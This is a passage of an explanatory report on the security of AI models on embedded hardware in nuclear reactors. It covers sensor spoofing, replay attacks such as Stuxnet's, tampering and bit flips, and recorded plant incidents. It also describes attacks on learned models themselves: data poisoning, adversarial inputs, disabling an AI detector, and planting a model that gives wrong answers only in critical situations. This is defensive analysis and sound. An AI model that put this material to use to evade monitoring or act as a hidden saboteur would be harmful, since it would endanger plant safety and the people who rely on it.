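# Security and resilience of AI on embedded hardware in nuclear reactors

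## What a smart reactor is and what AI does in one

A smart reactor is a nuclear reactor whose monitoring or control relies on digital sensors and learned models. A learned model is a program whose behavior comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. For example, a model fitted to years of vibration readings from a coolant pump might flag when the pump starts to vibrate unusually. Some designers want to run these models on edge hardware, which means small computers and chips beside the equipment they serve, rather than in a data center.

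In the United States in 2026, learned models check instruments and search documents at commercial plants, and one has helped adjust the power of a small university reactor. Designers plan larger roles for them in new reactors, some of which would stand in remote places with few staff. An intruder could alter a model or feed it false measurements, and a model could give wrong results if the chip it runs on fails. How serious either problem would be depends on where in the plant the model is used and what its output can affect.

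### How a reactor is measured, controlled and tripped

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei and each split frees more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the power and pulling them out raises it. Operators know the state of the core only through instruments. For research reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, lists the main measurements: neutron flux (the flow of neutrons, which follows power closely), fuel temperature, the flow, temperature and level of the coolant, and radiation. The control system uses such readings to hold power at the level operators choose. A protection system monitors many of the same quantities so that it can trip the reactor, which means shutting it down rapidly, normally by dropping the control rods. Engineers use the term "instrumentation and control"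 for all the sensors, controllers, actuators and displays.

The way a trip works varies between reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the sequence in a common type of pressurized water reactor. It starts in an instrument rack with a bistable, a switch that flips when a reading passes a set value. The bistable actuates relays in two parallel sets of logic. Each set checks whether enough relays have acted and, if so, opens the breakers that feed the rod drives. In General Electric's boiling water reactors, according to Idaho National Laboratory, valves open and pressurized water pushes the rods up into the core. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. The trip button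 cuts power to the magnets that hold the rods, and the rods drop fully into the core in less than a second. The only heat still produced is decay heat from the radioactive products of fission.

Protection systems have long had to cope with bad sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains a common scheme called "one out of two taken twice". Four sensors measure the water level in the reactor vessel, two in each of two trip channels, and the reactor trips only if at least one sensor in each channel sends a trip signal. A single broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The scheme assumes that sensors fail independently, but a deliberate attack could make several fail together.

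Most of this equipment was originally built with analog circuits and relays, and much of it still uses them. In January 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the two-unit Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one, the first retrofit on that scale at an operating US plant, according to its announcement, *NRC Approves Major Digital Upgrade for Commercial Reactor Safety System Controls* (2026). The project costs $167 million, and the plant's owner, Constellation, will install the new system in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. A digital protection system need not contain a learned model, because programmers can write out its logic in full and inspectors can read it. But digital equipment makes learned models possible by turning the state of the plant into data that a program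 can use.

A plant can also acquire digital parts without anyone deciding to build a smart reactor. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Lackner and Zarka, 2026) puts the average age of the world's nuclear plants at 32 years and warns that replacement parts often come with built-in networking, which the plant cannot always switch off and the maker may not clearly label. In new plants, the computing can be outdated by the time the reactor is built. The design behind Barakah-4 in the United Arab Emirates dates from 1992, and the unit entered commercial operation in 2024. Developers of small and advanced reactors can plan for digital systems from the start. Idaho National Laboratory's *Nuclear Cybersecurity* describes these designs as "digital-native", with features such as remote monitoring and semi-autonomous operation.

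### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe the network of an industrial plant with the Purdue model, which divides it into layers. A temperature reading starts at Layer 0, among the sensors and the actuators that move valves and rods. It passes to a controller in Layer 1, typically a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads its inputs and issues commands in a fixed cycle. From there it goes to the operators' screens in Layer 2 and to the servers in Layer 3 that gather data for the whole site. Layer 4 is the business network outside. Controllers and actuators exchange data in both directions. Higher up, a plant may put firewalls or data diodes, devices that let data out and nothing back in, between the control network and the outside. (The security levels in US nuclear guidance are a separate scale, on which level 4 has the strictest protection.)

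Computing power is scarce in the lower layers, so a controller there can run only a small model with a narrow task. Dahm and colleagues note that an industrial controller has at most about 512 MB of memory and a single processor running at 1 GHz, and that data arrive at anything from one reading a second (1 Hz) to a thousand (1 kHz). At 1 kHz, the processor has a million clock cycles between readings. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, at one multiplication per cycle, would use every cycle and leave none for the control program. Memory is less tight, but a model of 128 million numbers at four bytes each would fill it, and large language models have billions.

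### What learned models do in 2026

The best-established use of AI in a reactor is checking sensors. Neutron detectors inside a boiling water reactor drift as they wear, and plants must recalibrate them about every two months, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2025). If too many go wrong, the plant has to cut power or shut down, which can cost millions of dollars a day. The company Blue Wave AI Labs began testing machine-learning models for this task at the Peach Bottom and Limerick plants in 2022. In 2023 its tool flagged sensors at Limerick 2 that seemed to have drifted, operators took them offline, and the next calibration confirmed that they had been reading wrongly, according to the US Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). The department,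 which supported the project, did not say how many good sensors the tool flagged by mistake.

Fault diagnosis traces an abnormal reading to its cause. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* describes PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory tool that monitors a plant in real time, identifies which component could be causing the symptoms, and uses a language model to explain the result to staff. Slashdot reported that no commercial nuclear plant had adopted the tool as of April 2025.

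A digital twin is a model of a plant that is continually updated with live data. It makes forecasts and may also send advice or commands back to the plant. Idaho National Laboratory envisages a twin for each pump, valve and heat exchanger, joined into a twin of the whole reactor. Such a twin would estimate how long a part has left, so that crews could replace it when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. Modern Power Systems reports that PUR-1 has a twin that takes in live measurements and makes predictions. Commercial plants have used forecasting more narrowly. *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Blue Wave, Constellation and Southern Nuclear won an international award in 2025 for a machine-learning model that forecasts thermal limits, the bounds on how hard the fuel may run.

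AI that advises staff has spread fastest. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October 2026 that vendors had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted. Much of this AI searches documents. The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, answers questions using regulations, technical reports and records of past events. Its developer, Atomic Canyon, was still working on a troubleshooting assistant when it launched NIVA in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A competitor, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners. *IEEE Spectrum* added that both companies' language models give their output to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". A wrong answer from a document assistant can mislead an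 engineer but cannot itself move a control rod, so the high rate of adoption is weak evidence about the security of AI in control systems.

Controlling power is the most ambitious job, and it is still experimental. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports that a team working from another state adjusted the power of PUR-1, first with an automatic control loop and then with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The reactor's own safety systems could override these controls throughout.

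New reactors are arriving faster than AI to run them. Four US microreactors, very small reactors that can be built in a factory and carried by truck or aircraft, reached criticality by 4 July 2026, a deadline set by President Trump. Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*, 2026), followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026) and Deployable Energy's Unity (Patel, *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*, 2026). Aalo Atomics' reactor was fourth, on 4 July (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of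 July 4th Goal* (2026) calls Aalo's test a "zero-power" demonstration, and the Antares and Valar tests were also zero-power. At zero power, a core sustains a chain reaction but makes almost no heat. Such a test confirms the physics of the core but does not show that the reactor can operate remotely or autonomously.

### Why designers want models at the edge

Distance is the first reason to use edge hardware. Developers hope to put small reactors in rural and remote areas and run several from one control center, according to Purdue University. Sending every reading to a data center and waiting for an answer would add delay, and no answer would arrive if the link failed. Lackner and Zarka write that processing data on site reduces delay, works without an internet connection, and reduces the amount of sensitive data leaving the site. Idaho National Laboratory expects autonomous operation to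 let fewer people run and maintain each reactor, so fewer people would be at hand if a remote link dropped.

However, small computers have limited capacity and are physically exposed. Some models need more computing power than a site can supply, and the controllers described above could hold only the smallest. Anyone who works on a pump can reach a computer in the pump room, and manufacturers, shippers and installers handled it before it got there. Idaho National Laboratory names insiders and the supply chain among the threats to advanced reactors. A chip close to the core also absorbs more radiation than one in an office. A server on the plant's premises is a compromise. It keeps the data on site and can be placed in a locked room, but the plant must buy and maintain it.

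Edge AI in reactors is still mostly a plan. Dahm and colleagues ran their models on a Layer 4 workstation with no limit on computing resources, and they judged such a workstation the most likely place for the models to run in practice. The July 2026 demonstration at PUR-1 depended on computers in Idaho and a commercial cloud in Virginia, both far from the reactor. Because reactor studies usually test models on large computers, evidence about small chips has to come largely from laboratories without a reactor.

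### Three threats, and AI as guard or target

Tampering means altering or reading out a device's hardware, software or stored model without authorization. An attacker could change the numbers that determine a learned model's output, or copy them to study the model's weaknesses elsewhere.

Sensor spoofing, also called false data injection, replaces true measurements with false ones. The model is unchanged and works as designed, but on false data. In a replay attack, one form of spoofing, the attacker plays back recordings of normal operation to hide what is happening in the reactor.

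Hardware faults can occur without an attacker. Radiation or a defect can cause a bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Depending on which bit flips, the model's output may hardly change or may become nonsense. Attackers can also cause bit flips, so faults are distinguished from tampering by their cause rather than their effect.

Control room operators may find it hard to tell these apart. Dahm and colleagues cite two incidents at US plants, one caused by malware and the other by an equipment malfunction, that both produced excessive network traffic and unresponsive devices. Denial of service, an attack that floods a device with messages until it stops responding, does not fit neatly among the three threats because it withholds data without falsifying any. A model that stops receiving readings may be unable to distinguish the attack from a broken cable.

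AI can either strengthen or weaken a reactor's security. A learned model can help detect attacks by comparing readings from across the plant and raising an alarm when they are inconsistent. This makes an attack harder, because a hacker has to keep dozens of sensor readings consistent with one another instead of faking just one. This use of AI is much of the appeal of secure embedded intelligence, Idaho National Laboratory's proposal to build computing and its protection into reactor components from the design stage.

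An attacker can also target the model itself. Lackner and Zarka single out data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from, and adversarial inputs, which exploit the way a model works to make it err. Even a model used to detect attacks can be a target, since an attacker who knows about it has good reason to disable it first. Research often leaves out that possibility. Dahm and colleagues, for example, assumed that their adversary could reach the controllers in Layer 1, but not the sensors in Layer 0 or the AI. This assumption keeps an experiment manageable, but a high score in such a test is evidence only of how well the AI detects attacks, not of how well it would withstand an attack on itself.

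### Reading a detector's score

Researchers grade detectors with a few standard metrics, and the same detector can look much better on one than on another. Suppose a detector gives each minute of plant data a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Three minutes contain an attack and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Five are normal and score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the alarm is set to sound above 0.5, it sounds for two of the three attack minutes and one of the five normal minutes.

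The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm, here one in five, or 20 percent. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks (two of three), and recall, the share of attacks that raised an alarm (also two of three). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1, which some papers write as 100 percent.

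AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC does not depend on where the engineer sets the alarm. The example has 15 pairs of an attack and a normal minute. The attack scores higher in 14 of them, all except the pair where the attack scores 0.4 and the normal minute scores 0.6, so the AUC is 14/15, or about 0.93.

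Attacks are far rarer in a real plant than in this example. If the same three attacks came among 500 normal minutes, with the normal scores spread as before, the AUC would still be 0.93 and the false-positive rate would still be 20 percent. But the detector would raise 100 false alarms along with its two correct ones, and F1 would fall to 0.04. A detector's F1 is therefore higher on a test set where attacks are common than it would be in a plant. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a detector that judges every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

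## What recorded incidents show

Incidents at working plants provide evidence that researchers did not arrange, unlike the attacks they choose for testing detectors. Dahm and colleagues list seven publicly known incidents at nuclear sites between 2003 and 2016. Two had no attacker, and three were data thefts or infections with no known effect on the plant. The other two were a worm that blanked a safety display and malware built to break machines.

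### Overloaded networks at Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry

On January 25, 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It sent out copies of itself so fast that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) told other plants that Davis-Besse lost its Safety Parameter Display System for 4 hours and 50 minutes and its main process computer for just over six hours. The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but the worm came in through a consultant's data line that connected to the company network behind the firewall. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but the engineers who maintained the plant's computers did not know about it.

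The operators lost information, but the control and protection systems kept working. SecurityFocus (2003) reported that the display had an analog backup unaffected by the worm, and that the reactor had been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its vessel head. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how a crew would cope with the same loss at full power. A learned model that took its data from the process computer would have had no input for six hours.

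A similar incident occurred at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 2006, though no worm was involved. On August 19, both of Unit 3's recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, stopped. Operators manually shut down the reactor, as their procedures required, because a boiling water reactor can become unstable at high power and low flow. The pump controllers had stopped responding, and so had a controller in the water-purification system on the same network. According to the NRC (2007), the plant's owner blamed excessive network traffic, and tests on site confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to lock up the pump controllers. The owner could not establish whether the purification controller had failed first and flooded the network, or whether traffic from another source had disabled both the pump and purification controllers.

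Members of Congress asked whether the regulator had conclusively found the source. The NRC (2007) replied that it had not, but it ruled out an outside attack because the control network had no connection to networks beyond the plant. That reasoning excludes a remote intruder but not malware carried in on a USB stick, although the NRC saw no evidence of any outside influence. The plant disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting and later installed firewalls, which would help against both a broken device and an attacker.

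### A software update at Hatch

On March 7, 2008, an engineer at the Hatch plant in Georgia updated the software on a business-network computer that collected data from one of Unit 2's control systems. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down, and that it stayed down for 48 hours.

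The plant's notification, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes an actual drop in the water level. The supply of feedwater failed, the reactor tripped from full power, and the water fell to roughly 90 inches above the fuel before emergency pumps restored it. The plant filed the notification within hours, while it was still investigating the cause. The two accounts are consistent if bad data from the reset disrupted the ordinary control equipment that supplies the water, and the protection system then responded correctly to a real shortage.

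Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, knew that computers on the business and control networks could communicate in both directions but had not yet fixed the problem. The engineer did not know that the new software would synchronize the computers. A data diode between the networks would have blocked the reset.

### Stolen data and infected computers

Other nuclear incidents involved no known loss of control. Dahm and colleagues list data thefts in 2014 at Kori in South Korea and Monju in Japan, and malware with unknown consequences at Gundremmingen in Germany in 2016. In 2019 India's nuclear operator confirmed that malware had infected an office computer at the Kudankulam plant.

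Stolen information can help an attacker prepare a more damaging attack. Many attacks on the nuclear industry have sought information about control networks, according to Dahm and colleagues. A smart reactor's archive of sensor readings would also be worth stealing. A thief could use it to train a rough copy of the plant's learned models and then look for inputs that fool the copy, with no risk of setting off an alarm at the plant.

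### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sensor spoofing. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium gas. The plant is not a reactor, but it uses the kind of programmable logic controllers found in Layer 1 of a reactor's network. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyzes the code and describes two separate attacks.

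The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in Natanz's centrifuges. These broke so often that the plant had a special protection system, which cut off failing machines and released excess pressure. Stuxnet took over that system's controllers, each of which handled up to 984 centrifuges, and intercepted the sensor readings before they reached the plant's own control program. When the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to the control program, the operators' screens and any software alarms. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. The malware then closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that it also falsified the calibration of pressure sensors to keep the relief valves shut. The code monitored the machines closely and could stop before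 they were wrecked, which suggests that the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors without revealing the cause.

The later attack, from 2009, commanded the rotors to speed up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that the attack suspended the control program, so the speed stored in the controller's memory stayed at its last normal value. Since rotor speed is normally constant, the unchanging value looked right. He found no playback of recorded rotor speeds in this attack, contrary to the common account repeated in an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Langner adds that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

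Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage either attack did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, and up to 10 percent, or about 870, broke in a normal year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment the code looked for. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

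The timing of the losses fits Stuxnet's speed attack better than its pressure attack. The code proves that the attackers had built a working replay, and the replacements suggest that machines broke. The public evidence does not show that both happened at once, so the usual account, in which operators watched a recording while their machines broke, is only partly established.

A learned detector that got its data from the same controller would also have received the recording. Dahm and colleagues made the same assumption in their experiment, where the AI received the same data as the operators' screens, including false data. A measurement that bypasses the controller, such as one from a microphone in the centrifuge hall, would have been harder to fake. The loop was also a clue, because the random noise in real readings does not repeat every 21 seconds. Theorists have worked out the conditions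 under which a defender can detect a replay.

### A safety controller and Poland's field controllers

The protection systems at Davis-Besse, Browns Ferry and Hatch all worked. Triton, malware that investigators found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached that plant's equivalent system. It tampered with a safety controller, a device that shuts a process down when the ordinary controls fail. The tampering caused an error, the controller stopped the plant as designed, and the search for the cause uncovered the malware. A more careful attacker might have left the plant running without dependable protection. This precedent becomes more relevant as reactors replace analog protection systems with digital ones.

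Attacks in Poland on December 29, 2025, hit devices much like the edge hardware planned for reactors, at sites that usually have no staff. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms. The intruders attacked the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator. In many cases they logged in with the manufacturer's default password, then installed corrupted software or deleted the device's files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new software before accepting it, but nobody had turned that feature on, and it had a flaw that would have let an attacker bypass it.

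A device that runs a learned model also has passwords and replaceable software, so the same attack would disable it no matter how good the model was. The intruders in the Polish incident only caused destruction, but a more patient attacker with the same access could install a model that works normally most of the time and gives wrong answers in critical situations.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a more serious intrusion, at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruders started at a wind farm, crossed the grid operator's private mobile network, and entered the plant through a small industrial controller with a built-in cellular modem and a default password. Plant staff said the intruders then stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked them with a new password.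 The turbine shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route, and it now advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot check how it is set up. The same advice would apply to a remote reactor that depended on such a network.

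### When an attack looks like an accident

The staff of the Polish heating plant assumed that an engineer from the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake, so they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it knew about the other attacks. When CERT Polska (2026) released the findings in August, it said the investigation had lasted more than three months. The operators had shortened the outage by resetting the controllers, but this erased the logs. The intruders had also wrecked the device they used to get in.

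At Hatch, a routine update stopped a reactor much as an attacker might have. The incidents at Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry also looked alike, but the Slammer worm at Davis-Besse was easy to recognize because its packets were all 376 bytes long. The traffic at Browns Ferry had no such signature, and its source remains unknown. At Natanz, centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures would not have pointed to sabotage.

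No one could have told these causes apart using only readings of pressure, speed or water level. Network records could sometimes have been enough, provided that copies existed where an intruder or a hasty repair could not erase them. A learned model given only process data may detect a problem, but it has little basis for identifying the cause.

### What an attack costs

Langner argued in 2013 that others could copy Stuxnet's tactics without the resources of a state. The Polish attacks support his argument where the aim is simple destruction. The intruders relied on default passwords and automated part of the work, and they failed to reach one make of motor drive, probably because they had not studied it properly. Deceiving operators is harder. At Natanz, the attackers had to know which valves to close and which readings to falsify to avoid setting off an alarm.

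The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a public assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, was published in July. Its entry on malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites, quoted by Pashby (2026) in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry". The entry covers both cyber and physical attacks, whereas the 2025 edition had a separate entry for cyberattacks on nuclear sites. The energy company EDF pointed out that the scenario involves no safety accident. The scenario describes a disruption that lasts until investigators have shown that critical systems are unaffected. An earlier version, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, similarly assumed a controlled shutdown as a precaution.

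The register's new scenario for water companies is more severe. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, destructive malware in this scenario leaves a company unable to monitor or control its systems, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a recovery time of several months. Dragos, an industrial security company, expects disrupting plant controls to become easier over the next three years and warns that isolating a plant from outside networks is becoming harder.

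These forecasts are more convincing for some parts of an attack than for others. The Polish intruders spent about a week scanning the heating plant's network and trying to log in to its devices, work that AI can speed up. To plan something like the pressure attack at Natanz, an AI would still need documents or data from the plant, so stolen files become more valuable as the rest of the attack gets easier.

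### The limits of incident data

The public record omits incidents that plants keep secret or never notice. Someone submitted a sample of an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it then. Langner thinks it might never have been identified without the later, clumsier version.

Neither the accounts of these incidents nor Dahm and colleagues' lists of nuclear and non-nuclear incidents include an attack on a learned model inside a plant. This is weak evidence of safety, because plants have had hardly any learned controllers to attack.

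A short record without successful attacks also cannot establish a low failure rate. If successful attacks occur at random at an average rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n reactor-years without a success, an analyst can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ten such years are compatible with one successful attack about every three years, and supporting a claim of less than one per thousand reactor-years would take about 3,000. The demonstration of learned control at PUR-1 adds almost nothing to that total. Real attacks also do not occur at random, so a controller could run for decades without being attacked, because nobody had a reason to attack it, and then fail at the first attempt.

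## Proposals for building security in, and the rules they face

Too few attacks are publicly known to prove any design safe, so the developer of a smart reactor has to argue from the design itself. Idaho National Laboratory wants designers to build computing and its protection into the reactor's components from the start. A more cautious approach keeps learned models separate from anything that protects the reactor and lets data flow only outward. US rules for existing plants favor separation, while a 2026 rule for advanced reactors gives designers more freedom to use embedded models.

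### Secure embedded intelligence

The proposal has roots in a workshop that the US Department of Energy held in July 2018 for more than 80 experts. In the workshop's report, Busby, Hackett and colleagues (2018) defined embedded intelligence as combining sensors, data analysis and fast physics simulation so that a machine can monitor and control itself and improve its own performance. They distinguished automated control, which repeats fixed actions and leaves decisions to people or to rules that people wrote, from autonomous control, which also diagnoses faults and adapts to changing conditions. One of their priorities was "autonomous control with inherent digital security", but they explained only the autonomy in detail. For security, they asked for a test platform on which cyber defense could evolve toward "digital immunity and resiliency", and they did not define either phrase.

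Steve Aumeier of Idaho National Laboratory, who co-chaired the workshop, developed the idea with colleagues in two papers. *Integrated State Awareness Through Secure Embedded Intelligence in Nuclear Systems* (Garcia, Aumeier and Al-Rashdan, 2020) reviewed embedded intelligence in nuclear power and other industries and defined the main concepts. *Secure embedded intelligence in nuclear systems* (2020), by the same three and Rolston, then set out a framework for designing and operating such plants and discussed its risks.

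Humberto Garcia summarized both papers in a talk whose slides appear in *Big Data, Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence* (Byrd, 2020). In his scheme, integrated state awareness supplies knowledge and secure embedded intelligence supplies reasoning. Together they estimate the plant's present state, predict its future state, work out the consequences of an action and choose what to do next. The computing runs at several levels, from edge hardware beside a component to a supercomputer. Engineers usually design a pump and then add instruments to it. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Aumeier and Garcia want them to design the pump and its digital twin together, so that the sensors sit where the twin needs them.

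Integrated state awareness means one consistent picture of the whole plant, assembled from digital twins of its parts. A heat calculation shows why this could help against sensor spoofing. Suppose 100 kilograms of water pass through a core each second and leave 10°C hotter. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the core must be producing about 4.2 megawatts. If an attacker changes the flow reading to 80 kilograms a second, the same calculation gives 3.4 megawatts, while the neutron detectors still indicate about 4.2. To hide the change, the attacker would also have to falsify the temperature rise to 12.5°C and adjust the readings from the pump motor and the steam system.

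Garcia's slides list "inherent, proactive cybersecurity" among the benefits, along with plants that protect and repair themselves. Aumeier went further, telling Idaho National Laboratory's writers that staff could quickly tell a faulty observation from somebody "messing with the system". The unsolved case at Browns Ferry gives reason to doubt this. A digital twin of the whole plant may well show that a reading is false, and perhaps which one, but not what caused the error.

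Garcia's slides call for research on architectures, information infrastructure, algorithms for the edge and for the whole plant, hardware, testbeds, pilot projects, standards and policies. A later project, Secure Automation for Advanced Reactor Innovation (SAFARI), took up part of this work, with Garcia as deputy technical director. The summary of the final report, the University of Michigan's *SAFARI*, presents better understanding of how to combine AI and digital twins with reactor physics as a key achievement. It also describes progress toward autonomous operation, flexible output and predictive maintenance, but no result on resisting attacks.

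### Can a computer be inherently secure?

The word "inherent" suggests a comparison with reactor physics. In many reactors, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. This effect doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem or sending a command, or on whether a broken valve or a careless operator caused the heating.

The consistency checks in a digital twin rely on the laws of heat, which constrain the water in the pipes but not the numbers a computer receives. An attacker who controls one reading will probably produce a contradiction, but one who controls every relevant reading can make the false data fully consistent with physics. Unlike an accident, an attacker can also study the checks and try again.

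A closer equivalent is a device that physically cannot do harm. An optical data diode, for example, has a light source on the plant's side and only a light detector on the other, so no software can send a command back through it. Memory that nobody can rewrite keeps its program even if an intruder gains full control of the network.

Mechanical limits can do a similar job. Suppose the gearing on a rod drive prevents power from rising by more than 1 percent of full power a minute, and the reactor trips at 110 percent. An attacker in complete control of the learned model would need at least ten minutes to push the reactor from full power to the trip point. Unlike a limit written in software, which someone could rewrite, this limit would hold no matter how the attacker got in.

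These features have limits, though. A diode cannot stop malware that arrives inside a replacement part. Permanent memory prevents repairs as well as tampering, and a learned model needs updates as pumps wear and fuel burns. Attackers can look for a way around any single barrier, so designers have to work out which routes of attack each feature blocks.

Mathematical proof gives stronger assurance than ordinary testing, though weaker assurance than physical safeguards. The software company Galois built a demonstration trip system for the NRC. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* reports that the system includes a three-core processor and that engineers checked the processor's design with formal methods, which use mathematics to establish that a design meets its specification. Formal methods suit a trip system because its job is simple enough to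 specify exactly. It must release the control rods if enough channels report a reading past its limit. No one can write an equally exact specification for unusual pump vibration, which is why engineers train a model to detect it.

The features that come closest to inherent security work by limiting what a learned model, or someone who has taken it over, can do to the plant, and none of these features is itself intelligent.

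### The case for segregation

Under segregation, the plant keeps learned models out of safety functions, sends data out through a one-way data diode, and relies on analog circuits or simple digital logic to trip the reactor. An attacker who takes over a model can then make it give bad advice but cannot move a valve.

The incidents support this approach because the analog display at Davis-Besse and the protection system at Hatch both worked when networked computers caused trouble. But the best argument for segregation is that defenders do not have to predict the attack. A diode blocks every inward message, including new kinds, whereas a detector has to recognize whatever an intruder tries.

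Segregation also has few drawbacks at present, because none of the jobs that learned models do in commercial plants requires a path back to the controls. It avoids a problem for the regulator as well. Byrd reports that Ronald Boring, a human factors specialist, asked at the 2020 symposium where Garcia spoke how a regulator could approve AI for safety applications when its workings are not transparent. The regulator does not have to answer that question for a model that has no safety function.

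Even with segregation, staff still act on a model's output, and they may leave a failing pump running if a false forecast shows it to be healthy. Barriers at the edge of the network also don't protect against a device that is already compromised when it arrives. Idaho National Laboratory has argued that air gaps, which leave a control network with no outside connection, and obscure protocols may not be enough, because they protect the boundary and not the digital equipment inside it. That is a good reason to protect the devices too, but not to remove the boundary.

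### What remote reactors need

Segregation becomes expensive at sites with few staff. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees, and a very small reactor earns little from selling power to cover their wages. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued for autonomous operation at remote sites with little operator support. Garcia estimates in his slides that this could save 15 to 50 percent or more of fixed operating and maintenance costs, but does not show how he reached the figure. Operators in another state would need to send commands into the plant, and a diode that only lets data out would block them.

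Advocates of autonomy also argue that it would make plants safer. At a workshop, Busby and colleagues said they expected machines to detect trouble earlier than people can, so that a plant would drift less far from normal and its protection system would have to act less often. They had not measured these benefits, but they noted that operators struggle to follow fast-moving trends and train to respond to symptoms instead of diagnosing causes.

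Embedded models could reduce the need for a remote link, because a reactor that can run itself for a week does not need a command channel that is always open. But the same reactor may have nobody nearby to notice that its model has gone wrong.

The two sides are closer than they appear. In the July 2026 demonstration at PUR-1, commands came from another state, but the reactor's own safety systems could override them. A commercial design could work the same way, with simple local protection that no outside message can reach and with remote commands and learned models limited to ordinary control. Runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked controller takes over when a complex one nears a limit, would add another layer of protection.

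If the protection system really is independent, an attacker is most likely to cause an unwanted shutdown. On a large grid, that is costly but manageable. For an Arctic town or a military base with no other source of power, a shutdown in winter could itself be dangerous. Whether segregating the protection system is enough on its own therefore depends partly on who the reactor supplies.

### Imagined attacks on a digital twin

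Spirito, Ly and Veretennikov (2023), in *Attack Surface Analysis of the Digital Twin and Advanced Sensor and Instrumentation*, divided a digital twin into three parts and described a hypothetical attack on each. The physical part is the plant's sensors, controllers and machinery, the digital part is the computers that run the models, and the communication part is the network that connects the two.

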